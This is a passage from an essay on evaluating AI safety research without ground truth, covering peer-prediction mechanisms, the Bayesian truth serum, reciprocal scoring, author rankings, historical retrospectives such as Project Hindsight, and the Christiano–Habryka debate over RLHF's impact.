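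Unfortunately, there are other equilibria. If all reviewers call every paper favourable, each scores −0.34 every time, and anyone who answers differently scores −0.62. Honest reviewers average only −0.63, so they would all score higher if they called every paper favourable without reading it.

Later designs address this problem. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) shows that, when judges choose between two answers, a small change to the design can make the honest equilibrium pay more than any other. Other designs use several papers at once. One pays two reviewers for agreeing about the same paper and subtracts how often they agree about different papers, so reviewers who praise everything earn nothing. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) covers mechanisms in which judges earn strictly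 more by being honest than by using any strategy that ignores their real opinion of the item.

But reviewers could still coordinate on something easy to see, such as which paper comes from the better-known laboratory. If they compared papers in pairs and always preferred that one, they would agree on every pair. Chance agreement is 50%, so they would earn 50 points. Honest reviewers who agreed 53% of the time, as the *TASTE* researchers did before discussion, would earn 3 points.

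Some experimental evidence suggests that these incentives can backfire. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly played a simple peer-prediction game. Some workers paid by peer prediction settled on untruthful strategies, and as a group they told the truth less often than workers with no incentive to be truthful. Telling the truth took no effort in that game, so the experiment doesn't show whether such payments would get reviewers to read more carefully. The review also found a 2020 test on long-term forecasting unconvincing, partly because every group did worse on average than random guessing.

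The organiser also has to know figures like the 85% and 45% in the example. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) gives this requirement as one of two main reasons people rarely use peer prediction (the other is the extra equilibria). Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the figures from past ratings, but alignment research has few of these compared with a film site.

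### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know these figures. Under his Bayesian truth serum, each judge gives an answer and also predicts what share of the judges will give each answer. One part of the payment is the logarithm of a ratio, the actual share of judges who gave the same answer divided by the geometric mean of the shares predicted for it. The other part rewards accurate predictions.

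Suppose judges compare papers A and B. On average they predict that 75% will prefer A, but only 60% do. For the first part of the score, everyone who chose A gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and everyone who chose B gets ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47. The organiser rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted.

This encourages honesty because a judge's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. A judge who prefers B knows of at least one person who does, so she should expect B to be more popular than A's supporters expect. The average prediction includes their predictions, so she should also expect B to be more popular than the average prediction. The argument requires that judges start from the same beliefs, reason correctly and expect the others to be honest. The original version of the method also needs many judges, though *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points to later variants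 for small groups.

Uninformative equilibria exist here too. If all judges choose answers by coin toss and predict an even split, every answer scores ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, and no judge can do better by switching. If all judges reported A when they believed B, and B when they believed A, they would earn the same as honest judges.

### Surprisingly popular answers

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose an answer. Its rule selects whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. In the example above, it selects paper B, although 60% of the judges prefer A.

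To see why this might be right, suppose A has obvious appeal and B has a merit that only some judges notice. If A is better, 90% of judges will prefer it. If B is better, 60% will still prefer A. The judges know these percentages but not which case they are in, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90% and average 75%. If only 60% choose A, fewer than the 75% predicted, the organiser can infer that B is better. Prelec told Scientific American, in *Hive Mind*, that some evidence is widely known while other evidence is "concentrated in small groups". A majority vote counts the widely known evidence again with every vote.

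Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, all with known answers. Many of the items were the same question put to different groups. People said whether the largest city in each US state was its capital, answered trivia questions, diagnosed skin lesions or guessed the market price of paintings. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

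Some of the questions suited the rule, which is meant to overcome misleading clues such as a state's largest city. It cut errors by 48% on those questions but by only 14% on trivia, even though the researchers had chosen the trivia questions so that the majority would get about half of them wrong.

The paintings are the closest parallel to research. Both art professionals and students assumed that expensive works were rare. That assumption is reasonable for one person, but a majority vote counts it once for every voter. The average professional had a 30% chance of valuing a $100,000 painting above $30,000, while the majority of professionals had only a 10% chance. The surprisingly popular rule mostly removed this bias, because a high price needed only about a quarter of the votes. Reviewers who know that outstanding papers are rare may be cautious in the same way, which could partly explain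 why the NeurIPS committees were better at spotting poor papers than good ones. But papers have no equivalent of a known price, so we can't check whether the rule would help.

Prelec and colleagues proved that the rule picks the answer best supported by the judges' evidence, assuming ideal reasoners and a very large panel. They acknowledge that the answer can still be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. Real judges may also be bad at predicting votes. Suppose 10% of researchers hold an eccentric theory and everyone guesses that only 3% do. The theory is then surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it over the opinion of the other 90%. Ideal judges would not underestimate the theory's support in this way, because they would know how many people would believe it if it were false.

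With only ten judges, the 15-point gap in the example could easily be chance. Even if 75% of all such judges preferred A, a panel of ten would give A six votes (60%) or fewer about 22% of the time. A judge who wants B to win can also cheat by predicting a lower vote for B than they really expect. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying judges by the truth serum to discourage this.

### Predicting the other team

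In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a simpler method. An organiser divides good forecasters into two groups and pays each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. The hope, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on.

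Forecasters rewarded for agreeing could also settle on an easy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize if they all give the same number. They could all say 0, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and each would be an equilibrium. If everybody knows that one of them always does the serious work, only the 500 million equilibrium remains. But this result assumes that serious work leads everyone to the same answer, which is doubtful for AI risk.

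In their first experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments), and a third group prizes awarded only by lottery. Median scores, where lower is more accurate, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. Prizes for matching the superforecasters therefore worked about as well as prizes for accuracy, although they did slightly worse on a second measure that used people's full range of estimates.

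However, the researchers had promised the superforecasters prizes for being right about the real outcomes, so the matching group was trying to match a panel that was trying to be accurate. When no answer will ever arrive, neither group's rewards can be tied to real outcomes, even indirectly.

The second experiment is closer to judging research because its questions were counterfactual. In August 2020, two teams, with a total of 22 forecasters in the final sample, estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams did not communicate, and their rankings of the policies by lives saved correlated at 0.83. Some later studies agreed with parts of the ranking, such as the low place of bans on gatherings of more than 50 people. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked best among single policies.

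The forecasters' median prediction for total deaths in 2020 with no new policy was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been almost 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had read many of the same epidemiological models and news stories, so their close agreement on the policies may also reflect shared sources. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

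*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed using the method to judge which options would most reduce existential risk. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held the same year, used it for questions whose answers were decades away. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted those of other participants. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters paid only for matching the experts would have had a reason to write 3% without believing it. Asking participants for their own probabilities separately from their predictions of others' keeps such disagreements visible. But the tournament asked for forecasts of the danger and did not score anyone on how much a piece of safety research had reduced it.

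### Asking the authors

Authors know things about their papers that reviewers don't, such as which result barely worked, but they also want their papers accepted. Authors with several submissions rank them from best to worst under the Isotonic Mechanism, which the statistician Weijie Su devised in 2021. The mechanism then adjusts the reviewers' average scores to fit that order, changing them as little as possible (in squared distance). If reviewers give an author's first, second and third-ranked papers average scores of 5, 7 and 4, the adjusted scores are 6, 6 and 4.

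An author can't raise all her papers' scores at once, because the adjustment leaves their total unchanged. The proof that honesty is her best strategy assumes, roughly, that an extra point is worth more to her when a score is already high. That assumption fails if she only wants to get as many papers as possible over a threshold. Suppose reviewers give her best paper 8 and another 5.5, and the conference accepts anything above 6. If she falsely ranks the weaker paper first, both scores become 6.75 and both papers get in.

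Organisers of ICML, the machine-learning conference, tried the mechanism in a 2023 survey that had no effect on decisions. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average squared error of the scores fell from 2.55 to 2.17 for authors with two submissions, and from 2.16 to 1.00 for the two authors with 17 submissions each. Critics worried that the mechanism favours large laboratories. A version that ranks papers only within topics spreads the gains more evenly and still reduces error by about 21% overall. Only 24.3% of authors had more than one submission, but 77.0% of papers had at least one such author.

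Measuring error normally requires the right answer. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) instead used the score a paper could expect from reviewers in general. The results therefore show that authors' rankings help predict what more reviewers would say, including any taste those reviewers share. Su and colleagues also report that the rankings strongly predict citations, but this again checks one unvalidated measure against another.

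Even so, authors' rankings have an advantage over the other measures. When a researcher compares two of her own papers, her reputation is the same for both, so it can't explain her preference. But because authors rank only their own papers, their rankings can't compare papers with no author in common, such as the 2017 paper on human preferences and the 2019 paper on learned optimisation.

This depends on authors ranking honestly when the rankings affect decisions. They may rank a paper too highly to help a student who needs a job, and they can learn from one conference how to manipulate the next. ICML 2026, which received 26,600 submissions, used the adjusted scores in its decisions as part of a randomised experiment, and Su and colleagues expected to report the findings later in the year. Su and colleagues recommend using the scores mainly to show senior reviewers which papers need another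 look, which gives authors less to gain by lying.

### Honest reports of a shared mistake

Peer prediction would work just as well if reviewers in the worked example were responding to elegance instead of value. Suppose they like 85% of elegant papers and 45% of plain ones, and elegance has nothing to do with value. Every number in the table would stay the same. The journal would still pay reviewers for reporting their impressions honestly, and it would get accurate information about which papers they find elegant.

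The other methods have the same limit. They can stop a judge from flattering a colleague or hiding an unpopular opinion, but they can't correct a mistake that everyone makes sincerely. If every alignment researcher overestimates how well a technique will work on more capable models, the truth serum will reward them for reporting that overestimate, and two teams of forecasters will agree because they share the same error.

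Honest reports would still be useful. A researcher who depends on an AI company, for example, may hesitate to criticise its work. Any such pressure adds to the errors that judges share. A payment for honesty could reduce the pressure if it were larger than what the judge stood to lose. Miller and colleagues make the same point about conflicts of interest. But a few hundred dollars is unlikely to be enough for somebody whose career is at stake.

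### When the judges know each other

No published study appears to have used any of these methods to judge AI safety research specifically. Some researchers have used peer prediction to test whether language models answer honestly, which is a different task. ICML includes safety papers, but Su and colleagues do not report results for them separately.

A small field would make most of the methods harder to use. Peer prediction requires the computer to predict the next reviewer's report at least as well as the judge can. A judge who knows that the next reviewer dislikes purely theoretical work can predict that report better than the computer, and may adjust her own to match. Miller and colleagues compare this to employees telling the boss what they think the boss wants to hear. One defence they suggest is to choose the comparison reviewer at random after the reports are in, but this helps less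 if most of the possible reviewers learned the subject in the same few places and have similar opinions.

The surprisingly popular rule has a related problem, because it depends on a gap between the predicted vote and the actual one. Researchers who have argued with each other about interpretability for years may be able to predict their colleagues' votes almost exactly. The gap would then be close to zero, and a few votes would decide the result.

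Reciprocal scoring could also discourage judges from using what only they know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a piece of information, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%, so a forecaster who has it can safely use it. With a team of 12, the chance is 28%. But some of the most important evidence about a safety technique may be an unpublished test inside a company, which nobody on the other team could find. A judge who had seen the technique fail that test would score better by predicting the opinion of people who didn't know about the failure.

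## Does looking back years later settle what research was worth?

A panel that judged a 2017 paper in 2027 would know things that no reviewer could have known when it appeared. Even after five years, other researchers have had time to repeat a paper's experiments, companies have adopted its method or dropped it, and critics may have found a mistake in its proof. An unpublished test that only one judge had seen may also have become public knowledge.

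But a paper's true value depends on what would have happened if it had never been written, and waiting adds hardly any evidence about that. It may even become harder to work out, since after ten years so much else has come to depend on the paper.

### Working backwards from weapons and inventions

In the 1960s, two US government agencies looked back at successful technology to find out which research had made it possible. They reached opposite conclusions about basic research, which aims to understand something without an application in view.

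The Defense Department's study was Project Hindsight. Teams of scientists and engineers searched 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, a howitzer and a navigation satellite, for science or technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had not used. They asked the engineers who had used an idea where they got it, then interviewed that source, and so on back to the originator. They called each step they found an "event", meaning a novel idea and the work that tested it. The final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), covers 710 events.

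The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, responded with *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES). The Illinois Institute of Technology prepared it for the foundation in 1968.

| | Project Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 weapon systems and other military equipment | Magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory), the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry) |
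| How far back | 1945, about 20 years | As far as the 1850s |
| Events | 710 | 341 |
| Share from research with no application in view | About 0.3% | About 70% |

The time window explains part of the gap. In TRACES, 70% of the basic research events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the applied research events. Basic research made up about 70% of all TRACES events, applied research 20% and development 10%. If we exclude everything older than 20 years, as Hindsight in effect did, the share of basic research falls to between 48% and 63%, depending on how many of the development events are recent. That is still far above Hindsight's 0.3%.

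Hindsight's comparison with earlier equipment also excluded a lot of science. Newton's laws, for example, got no credit for a missile if its predecessor also relied on them. In *Project Hindsight* (*Science*, 1967), Sherwin and Isenson reported that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvements existed when the older system was designed. The final report warns against drawing conclusions from this about the value of scientific knowledge as a whole, and says it is doubtful that people who knew no wave mechanics could have invented the transistor. Yet the study counted the transistor as one event, the same as a much smaller improvement.

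The TRACES teams made choices that had the opposite effect. They picked new kinds of product, which probably owe more to recent science than a new model of an existing missile does, and they stopped counting events when the product was introduced. Hindsight also counted engineering done after development began, which made up about 41% of the events for the Lance missile and 60% for Minuteman II. Each TRACES team classified its own events, without rules as detailed as Hindsight's, and some work on new materials could have fit either category.

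Each study favoured the kind of research its sponsor paid for. This does not necessarily mean anyone was dishonest, because the choice of starting points, time window and categories was enough to produce either answer.

Neither percentage measures value. Hindsight's planners had wanted an index of the return on research spending, but according to the final report they did not get one. Most of the advances had been used in more than one weapon, and each weapon's improvement came from many advances working together, so the credit could not easily be divided. In *The Evaluation of Research Supported by a Mission-Oriented Agency*, a study for the Defense Department, Molandet (1971) found some promising quantitative measures of scientific excellence, but could not tell whether they were valid without an independent measure of excellence to check them against.

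Hindsight also shows how easily a record of what happened can be mistaken for evidence of what would have happened otherwise. The Defense Department had paid for roughly 60% of the relevant research in the period, but 95% of the knowledge used in its weapons came from work it had supported directly or indirectly. The report concluded that the department could not rely on anyone else to produce this knowledge. But the interviews could only show who had paid for the work, not who would have paid if the department had not. Industry might have done some of it a few years later.

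### Judges who know how it turned out

Knowing how something turned out also makes it hard to judge how likely that outcome looked beforehand. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. People who were told that the British had won gave it 57%, even though they were asked how likely it had looked beforehand. Fischhoff also found that people were largely unaware of this effect and overestimated what they would have known without being told.

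This hindsight bias matters most when people judge a past decision. A funder may have been right to back a project with a 10% chance of success, even though the decision will probably look foolish in ten years, or visionary if the project succeeds.

Project Hindsight's investigators looked at a sample of important scientific contributions from people who were not the recognised experts of the time. In a fairly consistent pattern, colleagues had known about the work and disagreed sharply about its merit, and the researcher had left the group and found new funding. This suggests that peer review at the time would have been a poor guide to which of these projects the military would later use. It does not show how often a funder should back researchers like these, because the investigators began with work that had ended up in a weapon. For every such researcher who was right, there may have been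 ten who left their group, found new funding and produced nothing, and the study would have missed them.

The same survivorship problem affects later studies of this type. Chait, Lyons and colleagues drew lessons from 2004–2006 studies of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which had reached full-scale production. Any factor these four have in common could also be common to the weapons the army cancelled.

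A retrospective review can also happen too early. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900, so a panel that met after 10 or even 30 years would have dismissed them. In TRACES, basic research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation it contributed to. Someone who waits that long to evaluate safety research may be too late to act on the results.

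When recognition comes, it may go to the wrong person or exaggerate what that person added. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed almost 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If Newton had never worked on calculus, we would still have had it from Leibniz. A later panel may credit Newton with the full importance of calculus, even though his counterfactual contribution was much smaller.

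Fame makes these errors worse. Traag found that publication in a prestigious journal multiplies a paper's citations. A paper with many citations gets more readers, some of whom build on it. Ten years later, the panel can't easily tell whether the literature that relies on the paper grew because the paper was better than its rivals or because more people had read it.

### Awards for papers that lasted

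Several machine-learning conferences give test-of-time awards to papers that are about ten years old. These awards can be compared with the original reviewers' judgments. In some years, the NeurIPS committee has started with a shortlist of the most cited papers from the period. Awards from those years can't show that citations identify valuable work, because a paper had to be highly cited to be considered.

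The awards do show that a paper's ideas have stayed in use. In 2024 ICLR gave its runner-up prize to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which had shown ten years earlier that changes too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Other researchers have confirmed this many times, and a large field now studies it. The paper was clearly sound and influential, but an award committee has no special way to tell whether it has made a catastrophe less likely.

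Stories about winners who struggled with reviewers are common. NeurIPS gave its 2023 award to a 2013 paper on word2vec, a method for representing words as lists of numbers. The paper's first author, Tomas Mikolov, recalled that ICLR had rejected the group's earlier paper on the method. As with Hindsight's mavericks, we can't estimate how often reviewers are wrong from such cases, because that requires looking at all the submissions, including the forgotten ones.

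The closest available test is the follow-up of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, in which reviewers' scores hardly predicted citations among accepted papers. Best-paper awards predicted citations somewhat better in a study by Wainer, Eckmann and Rocha (2015), *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"*. A best paper from a computer science conference had about a 72% chance of getting more citations than another paper from the same conference, though the award itself may have brought some of those citations. Both studies use citations as the later verdict, so neither avoids the circularity.

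### Second looks at AI safety work

LessWrong has its own version of a test-of-time award. Every December since 2019, its users have nominated posts from the previous calendar year, reviewed them in writing and voted. Users can vote for or against a post, and strong votes take a disproportionate share of their vote budget. Posts are between about one and two years old by then, so the initial excitement has passed. The written reviews can be more useful than the ranking, because a reviewer may report having used an idea or point out a claim that has since proved wrong.

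Two years is short for this kind of research, though. When users ranked the introduction to the 2019 paper on learned optimisation so highly in early 2021, ChatGPT did not exist and there was little direct evidence about whether advanced models would develop their own objectives. The vote showed that experienced users still found the concepts useful. But it was not independent of the post's original reception, because many of these users had probably admired the post when it came out, and they could see how popular it had been.

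Sempere looked at outcomes instead, in *2018–2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees: How did they do?* (2021). The Long-Term Future Fund supports people and projects that aim to reduce risks to humanity's future, including risks from AI. He compared what 23 grantees had achieved after about two years with what one might have expected. He worked mostly alone and from public information.

| Sempere's verdict | Grants | Money |
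|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

He left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Of the 17 grants he could judge, 11 (65%) met or exceeded expectations. But he had very little information about another six, and that group received more money than any other. The success rate would be 48% if all six failed and 74% if all six succeeded.

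Funders can use this audit to check whether grantees produced what they had planned. But it measures success against expectations, so a grantee who was expected to write one paper and wrote two did better than expected, even if neither paper mattered. Sempere also did not try to work out what the grantees would have done without the money. He asked six people that question about larger grants a year later.

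### The case of learning from human feedback

The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences is now old enough to reassess more fully. Its technique, in which people rated video clips, became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For chatbots, people rate written answers instead. By 2023 RLHF was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Nobody disputes that it worked or that companies adopted it.

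In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended that research's effect on risk. He had never expected simple RLHF to be enough, because people can't always tell whether an AI system's actions will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it. But he writes that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, and so took no interest in these harder problems. He argues that RLHF showed such training was practical, gave safety researchers experience of making an idea work, and provided the machinery for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

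Christiano's critics mainly object that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF made little difference to companies' income at the time, and that imitation, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody else would develop it. In his view, without this work companies would have had similar products at almost the same time, but safety researchers would have started on the harder problems later.

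Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave a different account of what would have happened without RLHF. In the comments on Christiano's post, he argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released in 2020. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in the meantime except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of the same people worked there. He estimated that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of about $10 billion to investment in AI, and he said it had set Google and Microsoft racing each other. On this view, much of that would not have happened when it did without RLHF.

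Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. It then turned out that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. Ten billion dollars was only 2–5% of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree. They then gave rough estimates of how much sooner powerful AI would arrive:

| Whose estimate | What is taken out of history | How much later powerful AI arrives |
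|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT and its effect on investment | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano added the first estimate in a later footnote, guessing that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period. Three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days, so the two guesses are at least consistent.

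The exchange made progress by showing that the apparent disagreement about ChatGPT's effect was partly about the definition of investment. Most of the remaining gap came from Habryka's belief that money attracted by ChatGPT would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as other AI spending. But even a precise figure in weeks would not settle whether RLHF was good for the world, because neither of them expressed the benefit to safety in weeks. Speeding up AI by 16 weeks might be acceptable if important safety research started two years earlier as a result, while even one week might be too much if that research never came to anything.

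### Whether imitation would have done as well

Part of the dispute is about a technical fact, whether chatbots trained by imitation would have been nearly as good. Evidence on this came from two OpenAI models, one trained by imitating the answers that people rated highest and a successor trained with full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the improvement was real but modest, while another commenter found the newer models clearly better at conversation. The successor may have differed in other ways too, so the improvement may not have come from RLHF alone. The commenters also disagreed about whether imitating highly rated answers was itself a form of RLHF. If it was, the comparison was between two forms of RLHF.

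A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot known as Sydney, which was hostile to some users. Habryka concluded from outsiders' guesses about its training that Microsoft had used imitation instead of RLHF and ended up with a product that wasn't commercially viable. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Habryka offered to bet that more imitation training would not fix the problem. This is how a reassessment should work, because the two sides disagreed about something a company could test, and each new model gave them more evidence.

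Their disagreement about who else would have done the work was much harder to resolve. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and argued that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good without Christiano's involvement. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

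Christiano and Habryka imagined removing different people from history. Suppose two teams are working on a method for the sake of safety, each a month from success, and nobody else would manage it for three years. If we remove either team, the method arrives at about the same time. If we remove both, it arrives three years later. Each team can truthfully say that its work made little difference, and a critic of the whole community can truthfully say that the community brought the method forward by three years. Which group we should remove depends on whether we are judging one researcher's decision or a policy that many researchers followed, and more evidence about what happened will not settle that.

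Hindsight bias may have affected this argument too. Habryka recalled Christiano saying before ChatGPT's release that RLHF was unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, but added that he might be misremembering. Christiano said his position had always been that someone would eventually develop RLHF. The two statements are compatible, and without a dated prediction neither Habryka nor Christiano could show how large an effect Christiano had expected.

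### The 2026 retrospectives

Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a series of posts by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, extends the criticism to the whole field. Ngo describes the alignment community's plan as advancing alignment faster than capabilities, and argues that its members instead played a major part in advancing capabilities. He traces ChatGPT to InstructGPT and WebGPT, two OpenAI projects that alignment researchers had worked on. InstructGPT used RLHF to train models to follow instructions. WebGPT let a model look things up online, and a member of the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Some people had justified WebGPT as a way to make models more honest.

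Ngo writes that Geoffrey Irving came to DeepMind from OpenAI's safety team, pushed the company towards large language models and then led work on a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo also cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He accepts Beth Barnes's point that this probably exaggerates the benefit of RLHF, because the smaller model had been trained to please such raters.

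This is good evidence that alignment researchers contributed to ChatGPT, but the method is the same as Project Hindsight's and has the same weakness. Tracing back from a famous commercial product will reveal how people helped build it. If Ngo had started from a safety test that stopped a dangerous release, he might have found some of the same people and the same technique, and credited them with reducing risk.

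Ngo doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because he thinks that judgment would take more reasoning about large-scale consequences than he can do reliably. His main conclusion is that people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals should not be trusted with great power, whatever the final effect turns out to be. To the claim that someone else would have built ChatGPT, he replies that the most likely people to do so were other researchers who said they were motivated by alignment, and that they were using the same excuse.

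Several readers objected that the series never says what should have happened instead. One asked what the ratio of alignment to capabilities would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggested that capabilities advanced faster because they were easier, especially when models were weak. In that case the bad ratio would not show that anyone had made a mistake, because perhaps no available plan would have produced a better one. A third pointed out that many people think the world is better off with Anthropic, because it has done more good alignment research than the company that would otherwise have taken its place would have done.

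These replies are strong against the claim that the community did harm, but weaker against Ngo's claim about trust. He can accept that capabilities were easier to advance and still ask why people described that work as alignment research. But it is hard to establish whether those people were sincere, and Ngo relies heavily on his own memory and on what colleagues told him.

Every retrospective has trouble crediting a group for holding back, a problem that Jan Kulveit of the research group ACS raised. In early 2023 his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their thinking, but decided not to publish these ideas and worked on theory instead. "You get ~zero credit for steps not taken," he wrote, and the group had trouble keeping people and raising money. If holding back was the most valuable thing a safety group did, a later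 panel would have no paper, citations or event to trace and would have to rely on the group's own account.

### Predictions that failed and arguments that could not

The clearest lessons from the RLHF dispute came from failed predictions. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways on fairly small language models. He now says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude, and he considers this the best argument against the impact of his work. If the later methods needed much larger models, researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other approaches. Ngo is harsher. RLHF was supposed to be a first step towards better ways for people to oversee AI, and he thinks that, roughly speaking, the next step never happened.

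This evidence weakens one of the main reasons for having developed RLHF early, which was the benefit that Christiano claimed. It doesn't show that RLHF was harmful.

Christiano's argument about overhang was that if people had avoided RLHF, they would have kept underestimating what AI could do, and progress would later have come in a more sudden and dangerous jump. Ngo notes that spending on AI has since grown enormously, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early progress would use up the easy gains and slow things down later. But a defender can always say that the jump would have been even worse without RLHF, and Ngo concedes that this makes one version of the argument unfalsifiable.

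Looking back is therefore most informative when the original claim was a prediction. Ten years is often enough to learn whether a result holds up, whether anyone uses a method and whether the expected next step arrived. Retrospectives can also be corrected on factual points like these. Ngo withdrew a claim that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper, after readers sent him evidence about it. When people disagree about who would have done the work otherwise, or how much worse things could have been, they mostly judge it later according to what they believed at the start.

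It would have helped a little if Christiano and his critics had written down in 2017 how long they expected another laboratory to take to develop RLHF without his team. But nobody could have checked those forecasts, because once the paper made the method public, no other laboratory needed to invent it.

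## Can forecasts of a later verdict replace the verdict?

A forecast is evidence only if something later shows whether it was right. Forecasters call that event the resolution. For a forecast about a paper's quality, it could be the verdict of a panel that reviews the paper some years later. Such panels are expensive, and a funder choosing between projects this year can't wait for them. If forecasters could predict the verdicts well enough, the funder could use their predictions now and pay the panel to review only a few papers.

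According to *Ideometrics*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on scientific questions in a 1990 article called "Could Gambling Save Science?" With invented numbers, the method works like this:

1. Define the verdict. For example, five named researchers will meet in 2031 and grade papers from 1 to 10 for how much they have reduced risk.
2. Collect forecasts of the grades now, for 200 papers.
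3. In 2031, draw 20 of the papers at random and have the panel grade only those.
4. Pay the forecasters by a proper scoring rule for how well they predicted the 20 grades.
5. Use the forecasts for the other 180 papers. The 20 graded papers show how far to trust them.

Nobody knows in advance which papers the panel will grade, so forecasters have a reason to forecast all 200 carefully. But the graded sample is only a rough check on the forecasts. If forecasts and grades correlate at 0.8 across 20 papers, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.55 to 0.92.

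Organisers can collect the forecasts in a survey or a prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, 100 points if an event happens. A price of 70 points means that the traders collectively give the event about a 70% chance.

### Will the result replicate?

Social scientists have tried forecasting later verdicts most often with replications, in which a second team repeats a study with new participants. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers had bet on 103 replications before anyone knew the results. It counted a final market price of 50% or more as a prediction of success.

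| Findings from | Number | Replicated | Market was right | Always guessing the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 63% |
| Economics journals, 2011–2014 | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, 1977–2014 | 24 | 46% | 75% | 54% |
| *Science* and *Nature*, 2010–2015 | 21 | 62% | 86% | 62% |

Overall, the markets were right 73% of the time, and surveys of the same people were right 66% of the time. The traders clearly knew something about which findings would replicate, although in economics they did no better than someone who predicted success every time. They were also too optimistic, since the average price implied that 63% of the findings would replicate and 49% did.

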